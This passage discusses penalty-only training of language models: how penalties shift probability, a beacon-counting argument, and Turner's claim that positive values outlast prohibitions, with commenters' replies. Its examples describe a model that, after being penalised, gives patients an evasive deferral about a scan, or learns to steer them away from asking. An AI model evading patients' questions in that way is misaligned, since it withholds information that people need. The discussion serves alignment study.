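| Penalties only, to make a model forget material | consistently toward the final responses |
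| DPO, prompts like those in training | no clear push toward the final responses |
| DPO, prompts from a related dataset | away at first, then toward |
| PPO and GRPO | against the rewards, with no stable direction of their own |

Penalties alone can therefore steer a model, but in PPO and GRPO they seem mainly to stop rewards from narrowing its output too soon. The test measures how training changed the model, not whether the change was an improvement.

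### Whether avoidance can set a target

According to a well-known argument, a learner can tell from avoidance what to leave but not where to go. The blog post *18. Positive Feedback is More Efficient Than Negative Feedback* (2025) extends the example of beacons in a field to other numbers of dimensions. One attractive marker at the goal is always enough, but a trainer using only repellent markers needs two on a line and at least three or four on a plane. The post estimates that D dimensions require at least 2D repellent markers, and probably more like 2^D, and concludes that people should praise what they want instead of punishing everything else.

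The estimate is too high if the trainer can choose where the markers go. If repulsion fades quickly enough with distance, D + 1 well-placed markers can hold an agent in place in D dimensions, so three are enough on a plane and four in ordinary space. But the number of markers needed still grows with the number of dimensions, and behaviour can vary along a great many dimensions.

Language models can learn from penalties alone because pretraining has already made some alternatives much likelier than others, and the penalty shifts probability toward the likelier ones. Wang and colleagues note that the penalty itself doesn't specify a target. The target comes from what the model already tends to do, which may not be what the developer wants.

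Suppose a policy writes the frank scan report 50% of the time, the polite deferral 40% and the gentler report 10%. A developer penalises the frank report until the policy stops writing it. Under the update rule above, the more likely alternative gains more probability, so the deferral ends up with at least 80%. Most patients then get an answer that tells them almost nothing. An attraction score would favour the gentler report over the deferral, 8 to 1.

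### Turner on prohibitions

In *Positive values seem more robust and lasting than prohibitions*, the AI safety researcher Alex Turner makes a related claim about what an AI system learns to value. He calls a learned tendency that influences decisions in particular situations a "shard". For example, a baby learns to drink juice in front of it, then to turn toward juice nearby, and later to walk to juice in another room. Each success reinforces the steps that led to it, so the tendency grows into an ability to plan.

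Turner doubts that "don't kill" would grow in the same way. It blocks an action when the occasion arises and otherwise has little effect, while the system's other goals keep developing and may lead the system to find ways around it. Turner therefore suggests training systems to want to protect and help people. In the post, Turner argues from intuition and presents no experiments.

One commenter thought the important difference was how much an agent's choices affect its reward. An agent that never comes close to killing anyone gets the same result whatever it does, so there is nothing to reinforce. The same is true of juice if the agent always carries a full dispenser or is in a desert with no juice. On this view, positive values last better only when reaching the goal is neither certain nor impossible.

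Another commenter argued that an agent has to plan to drink juice because few situations involve it, whereas most situations satisfy "don't kill". In a world where people died easily by accident, avoiding deaths would take planning too, and the prohibition might become more sophisticated. Someone agreed in reply but argued that some difference would remain, because drinking juice leads an agent to seek more chances to drink it, which doesn't happen with refraining from killing.

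Zhu and colleagues argue from the mathematics of the update that penalties stop changing a model once it stops making the mistake. They see this as an advantage because it protects what the model already knows, but the decline after long training on penalties alone suggests that the protection is incomplete. Turner sees much the same property as a weakness, because a tendency that is no longer reinforced can't adapt when the rest of the system changes. Both could be right, since Zhu and colleagues describe a model trained on one task and Turner is concerned with systems that keep learning.

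A third commenter shared Ngo's doubt about whether the distinction was real, but answered that adding a constant to two rewards can affect whether the agent seeks out the choice between them. If doing something else is worth 0, the agent has a reason to seek out the choice when the options are worth 2 and 1, and a reason to avoid it when they are worth −1 and −2. The agent prefers the same option in both cases, and the difference in whether it seeks out the choice disappears if the constant is also added to the reward for doing something else.

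A further objection was that this describes only an agent with the best possible policy. During learning, a positive reward strengthens whatever produced the action and a negative one weakens it, so two agents with the same preferences might generalise differently. This matters for a chatbot trained on whole conversations, which could learn to keep patients from asking about a scan if both the frank and the gentle answers have negative scores and changing the subject scores zero.
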